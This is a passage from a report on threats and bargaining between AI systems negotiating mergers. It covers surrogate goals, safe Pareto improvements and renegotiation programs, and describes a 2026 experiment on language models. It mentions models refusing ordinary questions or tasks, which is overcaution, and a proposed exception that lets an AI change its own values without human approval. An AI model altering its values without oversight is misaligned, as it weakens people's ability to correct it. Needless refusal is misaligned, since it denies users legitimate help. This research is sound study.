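### Why a strong party might accept such a rule

An AI that could win 0.79 with a threat has a reason to reject a rule that gives it 0.50. A comment on Diffractor's post suggests that the disagreement point should reflect what happens when talks break down, since parties will accept a rule that gives them more than they would get without a deal. By this standard, the threatener should accept, because carrying out the threat would leave it with −0.02. But it will hold out for 0.79 if it expects the target to give in. The rule therefore protects the target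 only if the target is willing to refuse other terms often enough.

The commenter also points out that if the parties always reach agreement, nobody learns what would have happened if they hadn't, and suggests using evidence from talks that did fail. Two AIs negotiating the first merger of its kind would have no such evidence, so they would have to rely on forecasts, which each side has a reason to slant.

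Like a joint defence, the rule is easiest to agree on before the AIs know which of them will be the threatener. On a straight frontier, the threatener gains what the target loses, so an AI that is equally likely to be either expects 0.50 with or without the rule. The rule benefits it only by avoiding preparation and failed talks. If talks without the rule would fail 4% of the time and lead to an executed threat, the rule is worth about 0.03 to it. Once the AI is more than about 56% sure it will be the threatener, it does better to reject the rule.

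AIs may also prefer different rules for reasons unrelated to threats. The first hot-dog vendor gets $120 more under the ROSE value than under the coco value, and the second gets $120 less. In the game where Alice can only pay, Bob would prefer the coco value, which gives him 60 instead of 40. If he insists on 60 and Alice insists on 40, their demands exceed the 80 available, so the talks fail. Bob then takes 40 and Alice gets nothing. Half of the possible total is lost because they couldn't agree on a rule, even though neither made a threat.

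## Redirecting threats to a harmless target

Refusing threats or insisting on a fairer bargaining rule can't prevent the harm if a rival has already committed itself to causing it. A surrogate goal limits the damage in this case. The target gives itself an extra goal that can be thwarted without serious harm, in the hope that rivals will threaten this goal instead of what it really cares about.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post. Yudkowsky independently proposed something similar.

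### How a surrogate goal works

In Baumann's post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can demand money by threatening to kill her. She changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now demand money by threatening to make the sphere, and if she refuses and he makes it, she is still alive.

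An AI that wants to prevent suffering could do the same before a merger, in three steps:

1. It adds a strong dislike of such spheres to its utility function. It sets the strength so that a rival can threaten it as effectively with spheres as with suffering.
2. It responds to a threat to make spheres exactly as it would respond to a threat to cause suffering. It gives in equally often and concedes equally much.
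3. It makes sure that threatening spheres costs the rival no more than threatening suffering, and ideally slightly less, so that the rival has a reason to switch.

The earlier threat would harm the target by 0.60 and the threatener by 0.02 if carried out, and would gain the threatener 0.29 if the target gave in. Suppose the target refuses 30% of the time, and the two AIs can still merge at 50:50 after the threatener carries out its threat. The table measures the target's losses by its original goals, which don't include spheres.

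| | Threat to cause suffering | Threat to make spheres |
|---|---|---|
| Target's loss if it gives in (70%) | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Target's loss if it refuses (30%) | 0.60 | 0 |
| Target's average loss | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Threatener's average share, net of costs | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The threatener does equally well whether or not its threat is redirected, so it has no reason to obstruct the change, though it might obstruct a commitment to refuse threats. Oesterheld and colleagues add that the threatened AI doesn't need to work out how strong its bargaining position is, whereas offering rivals a fixed payment to leave it alone would require it to estimate what they could otherwise have won.

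The improvement is smaller if carrying out the threat ends the merger. The target then loses its 0.50 share whenever it refuses, no matter which goal the rival threatens, so the surrogate goal reduces its average loss only from 0.53 to 0.35.

### Choosing the surrogate

The surrogate goal should matter only when someone makes a threat. Platinum spheres of one exact size almost never occur by accident, so Alice can ignore them the rest of the time. She could also make the goal dormant, so that she dislikes a sphere only if somebody makes it to carry out a threat. She would then need a reliable way to tell threats from ordinary trade, which Baumann considers quite difficult.

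It should also be hard to threaten both goals at once. Preventing murder would be a bad surrogate for Alice, because a single threat to kill her would target both. Even with an unrelated surrogate, Bob might threaten to kill her and make the sphere, to make the largest possible threat. Baumann therefore suggests a surrogate with no upper limit, such as a dislike that grows with the size of the sphere, so that Bob could strengthen his threat by threatening to make a bigger one.

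Making the surrogate as attractive to threaten as the real goal is harder. Better mining could make platinum cheap, and a shortage could make it too expensive to use. Threats to make spheres are also legal, unlike death threats. Other AIs that would punish a threat to cause suffering might ignore a threat to make spheres, and the surrogate would then make threats more profitable. If the surrogate instead made threats less profitable, a rival might punish the AI for adopting it, and would aim that punishment at the AI's real goals. Baumann suggests a rule that picks different surrogates in different circumstances, so that threatening the surrogate is always about as easy as threatening the real goal.

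The problem grows when several agents share a goal. A threat to kill Alice also pressures her relatives. If each relative adopts a different surrogate, Bob can pressure all of them at once only by threatening her life. They would do better to all adopt the same surrogate. But each might gain by switching to a rarer one that attracts fewer threats, so the shared choice may not last.

An agent can get these benefits without changing what it wants. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, April 2026) describes a policy of treating a harmless threat like a harmful one that would lose the threatener α times as much if carried out. If α is 1.1 and the threatener would lose 0.020 by carrying out a sphere threat, the target would respond as it would to a suffering threat with a loss of 0.022. A threatener that expects equal concessions from both threats would choose the sphere, because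 it loses less if the target refuses.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer later generalised surrogate goals into safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in how agents play that leave every party at least as well off, however the agents would otherwise have played. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's setting, the parties send delegates to play a game for them and can't assign probabilities to what the delegates will do. The parties can change the delegates' instructions, for example by forbidding some actions or telling the delegates to value an outcome more or less than the parties do.

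Suppose two countries plan to send delegates to negotiate over a territory and to go to war if the talks fail. They could tell the delegates to negotiate as they otherwise would, but replace any war with a lottery that gives each country the same chance of getting the territory as the war would have. Whatever the delegates demand, neither country ends up worse off, and if the talks fail, both avoid the destruction of war.

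To prove that such changes are safe, Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that delegates never choose an option when another is better for them whatever the other side does, and that delegates play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels. A delegate that dislikes spheres as much as its owner dislikes suffering faces the same game as before, with "make spheres" in place of "cause suffering", so it should give in to threats just as often.

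The proof compares the new instructions only with the original ones, but Oesterheld has pointed out that one party might prefer a third option. For example, a target might do better with a credible commitment never to give in than with either its original goals or a surrogate. Showing that a change makes everyone better off therefore doesn't show that everyone will choose it.

### Programs that renegotiate

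DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, tried to show when agents would choose such a change for themselves. Their agents have beliefs about what others will do and try to maximise their own expected utility. Each submits a program that can read the other's program before it acts. If *p* is a pair of programs and *f*(*p*) is the changed pair, the change is safe when

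*U*ᵢ(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *U*ᵢ(*p*)

for each party *i* and every pair *p*, with at least one party doing strictly better in some cases.

They build such a change from renegotiation programs. Each program contains a default, which is what the agent would have submitted otherwise, and a proposal for replacing bad outcomes. It works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it plays its default.
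2. If so, it works out what would happen if both sides played their defaults.
3. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement on it, they carry out the improvement.
4. If the proposals differ, both sides play their defaults.

DiGiovanni's agenda gives an example in which two agents are negotiating a merger and must agree on the values of their successor. Agent A demands a 50% share for its own values. Agent B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. If both submit only these defaults, B triggers the device. If they submit renegotiation programs, their demands stay the same, but when the talks fail, each tries to take over without using the device. Both are better off than if B had used it, though they still don't merge.

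The agents have to propose the same improvement, so they could return to the disagreement they were trying to avoid. Suppose two assistants each choose one of three times for a meeting. The first time is worth 3 to one assistant and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If they choose different times, there is no meeting and both get 0. Each assistant could propose its own favourite time as the improvement, and there would still be no meeting.

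In a more flexible version, each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept, and the two programs choose from the outcomes in both sets. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each agent has no reason to avoid programs that guarantee both sides a minimum. Each side's minimum is its lowest payoff on the Pareto frontier, which is 1 for both sides in the scheduling game. An agent can safely offer this minimum because it gives the other side no more than the worst deal on the frontier would. A rival therefore gains little by bargaining hard and relying on the minimum.

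When two AIs divide resources on a straight frontier, the worst deal for either side gives it nothing, so the guaranteed minimum is 0. With this guarantee, if the target refuses the earlier threat, it gets at least 0 instead of −0.60, and the threatener gets at least 0 instead of −0.02. This removes the disvalue, but the target may still get none of the resources. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that agents can't always count on more than this minimum, even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

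The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The agents must know each other's payoffs, submit their programs simultaneously and be able to read them exactly. Each must be certain that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. An agent must also accept an extra outcome if it expects to do equally well either way. The 2026 agenda also reports a flaw in the published version, which offers the fallback to any program of the right type, including one that bargains harder because of the offer. Withholding the fallback from such programs seems to solve the problem, but DiGiovanni had not yet confirmed this formally.

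### Testing surrogate goals in language models

The 2026 experiment by Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat threats against a surrogate goal like real ones. The surrogate goal was to prevent people from burning money. In one of the 101 scenarios, a fraudulent company threatens to spend a certain sum on spreading damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same sum of its own money instead. Each scenario also had a pointless version, in which the threatened act would affect neither goal.

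The models were versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and Claude 3 Opus from 2024. The researchers sampled 20 responses to each threat and recorded how often the model gave in. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the surrogate goal trivial to implement. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that this may come from the training text, where someone who threatens to bake nine very salty loaves probably has a reason to think the other person would mind. They rewrote the instructions until the models gave varied responses and ignored pointless threats more often.

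They then compared three main methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, or further training on examples, which they tried only with GPT-3.5. The third used separate conversations to detect a threat to burn money, rewrite it as the corresponding real threat, and respond to the rewritten version. The model making the final decision never saw the threat to burn money, so it couldn't refuse on the grounds that burning the money would be harmless.

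The researchers also ran the models through 1,216 scenarios in which nobody made a threat but the models could prevent money from burning. Ideally, the surrogate goal would not change their behaviour in these scenarios.

| Method | Match with responses to real threats | Approximate change in behaviour without threats |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, no written reasoning | Much worse than the other methods | More than 10 percentage points |
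| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | Much worse than the other methods | Slightly over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | 1 to 5 points |

The three-step method therefore worked best overall. Like fine-tuning, it generally didn't make models more likely to give in to pointless threats. The simple prompt had inconsistent effects on this, and it lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on ordinary tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions. However, GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats in the three-step method, leaving usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

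The tested models are old, and current ones might follow the simple prompt much better. But DiGiovanni reported in April 2026 that the models then available were still mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements.

The experiment tested how targets respond, but not whether a threatener would switch to burning money, which matters just as much. Each real threat also had a clear substitute, and only two responses were allowed. If a target could answer hostile adverts with its own campaign, it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. A real threat may also draw in a third party that wouldn't care if someone burned money.

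### Getting the threatener to switch

A threatener will switch only if it believes the target cares about the surrogate. Once Alice dislikes platinum spheres, she has a reason to keep this secret, since anyone who knows can threaten to make one. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the change before making it. AIs might also prove the change by letting others inspect or simulate them, or their designers could build in a surrogate goal from the start.

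Proof of this kind matters because an AI's behaviour may be poor evidence of its surrogate goal. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, points out that people learn what an agent values mostly by watching what it does. If an agent often acts to avoid death, for example, it clearly wants to live. But a good surrogate goal doesn't affect ordinary behaviour, so observers never see the agent pursue it. The agent could spend resources on preventing spheres to convince them, but that would leave less for its real goals.

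If the threatener thinks the surrogate is fake, it will threaten the real goal, and the target will be no worse off than if it had never adopted a surrogate. If the threatener has only slight doubts, the target can offset them by giving in to surrogate threats a little more often. In the earlier example, suppose the threatener sees a 5% chance that the target is bluffing and would always refuse a sphere threat. The target can compensate by refusing sphere threats 26% of the time instead of 30%. Its average loss is then about 0.21, still well below 0.38.

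The target could instead become less willing to give in to threats against its real goal, which would also encourage threateners to switch to the surrogate. But a careless threatener might not notice the surrogate, and the target would then be more likely to suffer the real harm.

The target also may not know how much the threatener would lose by carrying out each threat. Because of its reputation or its allies' reactions, the threatener might lose less by carrying out the real threat, even when the surrogate looks like the smaller loss from outside. The target can make the surrogate more attractive to the threatener, but it then has to concede more, because a threatener that would lose less by carrying out its threat can demand more. Baumann models this trade-off by treating both losses as random from the target's point of view.

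The table applies that model to the running example. The target's estimate of each cost has a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.10. The threatener raises its demand by half of whatever it saves, and the target gives in 70% of the time.

| Threatener's average saving from choosing the surrogate | Chance that it does so | Average harm avoided | Average extra concession | Net benefit to target |
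|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.090 | 0.020 | 0.070 |
| 0.10 | 76% | 0.137 | 0.042 | 0.095 |
| 0.20 | 92% | 0.166 | 0.072 | 0.094 |
| 0.30 | 98% | 0.177 | 0.105 | 0.072 |

An AI that cared only about its own average result would choose a saving of around 0.10 or 0.20 and accept that it would still face some threats against its real goal. Someone more worried about suffering than about the target's share would choose a larger saving. With typical errors of 0.01 instead of 0.10, a saving of 0.02 would redirect 92% of threats, for an average extra concession of only 0.007. Good information about rivals therefore makes surrogate goals much more useful.

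A threatener may also be unsure how much the target minds threats against the surrogate goal. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, shows that a cautious threatener might then prefer to threaten the real goal, even if the target is more vulnerable on average through the surrogate. Suppose the threatener values a vulnerability of *x* at 1 − 1/*x*, so a very low *x* is bad for the threatener and a very high one adds little. The threatener knows that *x* is 2 for the real goal, which is worth 0.5. It thinks *x* is equally likely to be 1 or 4 for the surrogate, which averages 2.5 but is worth only 0.375. The target would have to raise both possible values by more than a quarter before the threatener switched to the surrogate. If the threatener liked risk, the uncertainty could instead make the surrogate more attractive.

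### Whether harmless threats lead to more threats

Once carrying out a threat does no real harm, both sides may be tempted to act differently. If the target started refusing every sphere threat, a rival that expected this would get 0.48 by making one, but 0.70 on average by threatening to cause suffering, if the target still refused that threat only 30% of the time. The rival would go back to threatening suffering, and the target would lose the protection. So the target must keep giving in to sphere threats as often as before, even though refusing them is now harmless by its original goals.

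Vojta Kovarik, who formalised several objections to surrogate goals in 2021, thinks this condition will often fail. In Kovarik's example, bandits ambush a merchant's caravan. If the bandits are armed, the caravan gets 3 by giving in and −2 by resisting. The bandits could agree to leave their weapons behind if the caravan treats an unarmed demand like an armed one. But against unarmed bandits, the caravan would get 4 by giving in and 9 by resisting, so a merchant who knows that most bandits are unarmed will tell the caravan to resist. Bandits who foresee this will keep their weapons. Even if no merchant plans this, caravans that resist will earn more and may gradually replace the others.

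Kovarik concludes that safe Pareto improvements will work in some settings and fail in others. The condition is easiest to meet when whoever makes the later decisions really cares about the surrogate. Two people in a dispute could each hire a lawyer, whose pay would depend on how well the client would have done if the harmless threats had been real. The lawyers would know that the threats were harmless but would still bargain as if they weren't. An AI that changes its own goals immediately is in a similar position, because the agent making all the later choices will dislike spheres.

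Oesterheld warns that someone who plans to give an AI a surrogate goal in 20 years might meanwhile train it to bargain more aggressively, because failed talks will be harmless by then. DiGiovanni distinguishes two versions of the requirement. Under the weaker one, an AI must make the same demands whether or not its rival takes part in the arrangement. Under the stricter one, those demands must also match what it would have demanded had it known in advance that the rival wouldn't take part. An AI that demands 60% in either case, but would have demanded 50% had it known this, meets only the weaker version. Researchers haven't settled whether the stricter one is necessary.

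Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. DiGiovanni gives the example of a rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests allowing an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult anyone, although this would require a reliable way to tell a real surrogate goal from any other change of values.

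If other AIs don't punish sphere threats, threateners may also make more of them. In the running example, the target still gains overall unless threats become about 1.9 times as frequent. If all the threats are aimed at the surrogate, none causes suffering, however frequent they are.

Renegotiation can also encourage threats if it spares the threatener the loss from carrying them out. The earlier threat, if carried out, harms the target by 0.60 and the threatener by 0.30. When failed talks end the merger, the target can deter this threat by refusing slightly more than 16% of the time. If both sides agree that the threatener will do nothing instead of carrying out the threat, the target has to refuse more than 23% of the time. A surrogate that uses up as much of the threatener's resources as the real threat avoids this problem, but the threatener wastes those resources whenever the target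 refuses.

### Keeping the surrogate through a merger

The surrogate goal has to last at least until the handover is complete. If a rival set up a device before signing and nobody dismantled it, the surrogate goal also helps, because a device aimed at the surrogate will make spheres instead of causing suffering.

After the handover, the successor needs the surrogate only if outsiders can still threaten the successor. If they can, leaving the surrogate out would be a mistake, because the successor would care about suffering and outsiders would have no harmless target. Including the surrogate works well when only one party cares about suffering. The merger multiplies that party's whole utility function by one weight, so the successor's dislike of suffering and its dislike of spheres shrink by the same proportion, and threatening to create spheres remains as effective as threatening to cause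 suffering.

Copying a party's surrogate into the merged goal isn't always enough to redirect threats, because the other party may also dislike suffering slightly. Suppose the first AI dislikes a given amount of suffering and a sphere equally, at 1 unit each, while the second dislikes the suffering at 0.1 and doesn't mind spheres. If the successor gives both AIs' goals equal weight, it dislikes the suffering at 0.55 and the sphere at 0.50, so outsiders would get more from threatening suffering. To prevent this, the two AIs would have to strengthen the successor's dislike of spheres by at least 10%.

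The successor might also remove the surrogate later. Yudkowsky raised this problem for any agent with such a goal. An agent that cares about spheres has a reason to protect them from threats too, either by adopting a second surrogate or by deleting its concern for spheres. Baumann replies that the agent could commit to keeping its changed goals, for example by valuing them for their own sake. But a complete ban on changing its goals might block other changes it later had good reason to make. An updateless agent wouldn't need the ban, because it would keep responding to sphere threats if that was the best policy from the start.

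Surrogate goals don't give the target back the share it loses by giving in. Under Nash's rule, a sphere threat that the target treats as a loss of 0.60 moves the split from 0.50/0.50 to 0.79/0.21 in the threatener's favour, just as the real threat would. The merged weights, or the lottery over them, would still favour the threatener. Someone who checked only whether the parties had adopted surrogate goals could therefore approve a merger that rewards threats as much as it would without those goals.

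The target has to combine the surrogate with another defence, such as refusal, to protect its share. In the running example, refusing 94% of the time deters the threat even if the parties can still merge at 50:50 afterwards. That policy left the target with −0.08 on average against a rival that threatens regardless. If the rival aims at the surrogate, the same policy leaves the target with 0.48, because refusing no longer leads to real harm.

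The rival will threaten the surrogate only if the AI would refuse a real threat as often as it would refuse a threat against the surrogate. Baumann suggests adopting the surrogate before making any commitment to refuse threats. A rival that wants to punish the AI for that commitment would then also have a reason to target the surrogate.
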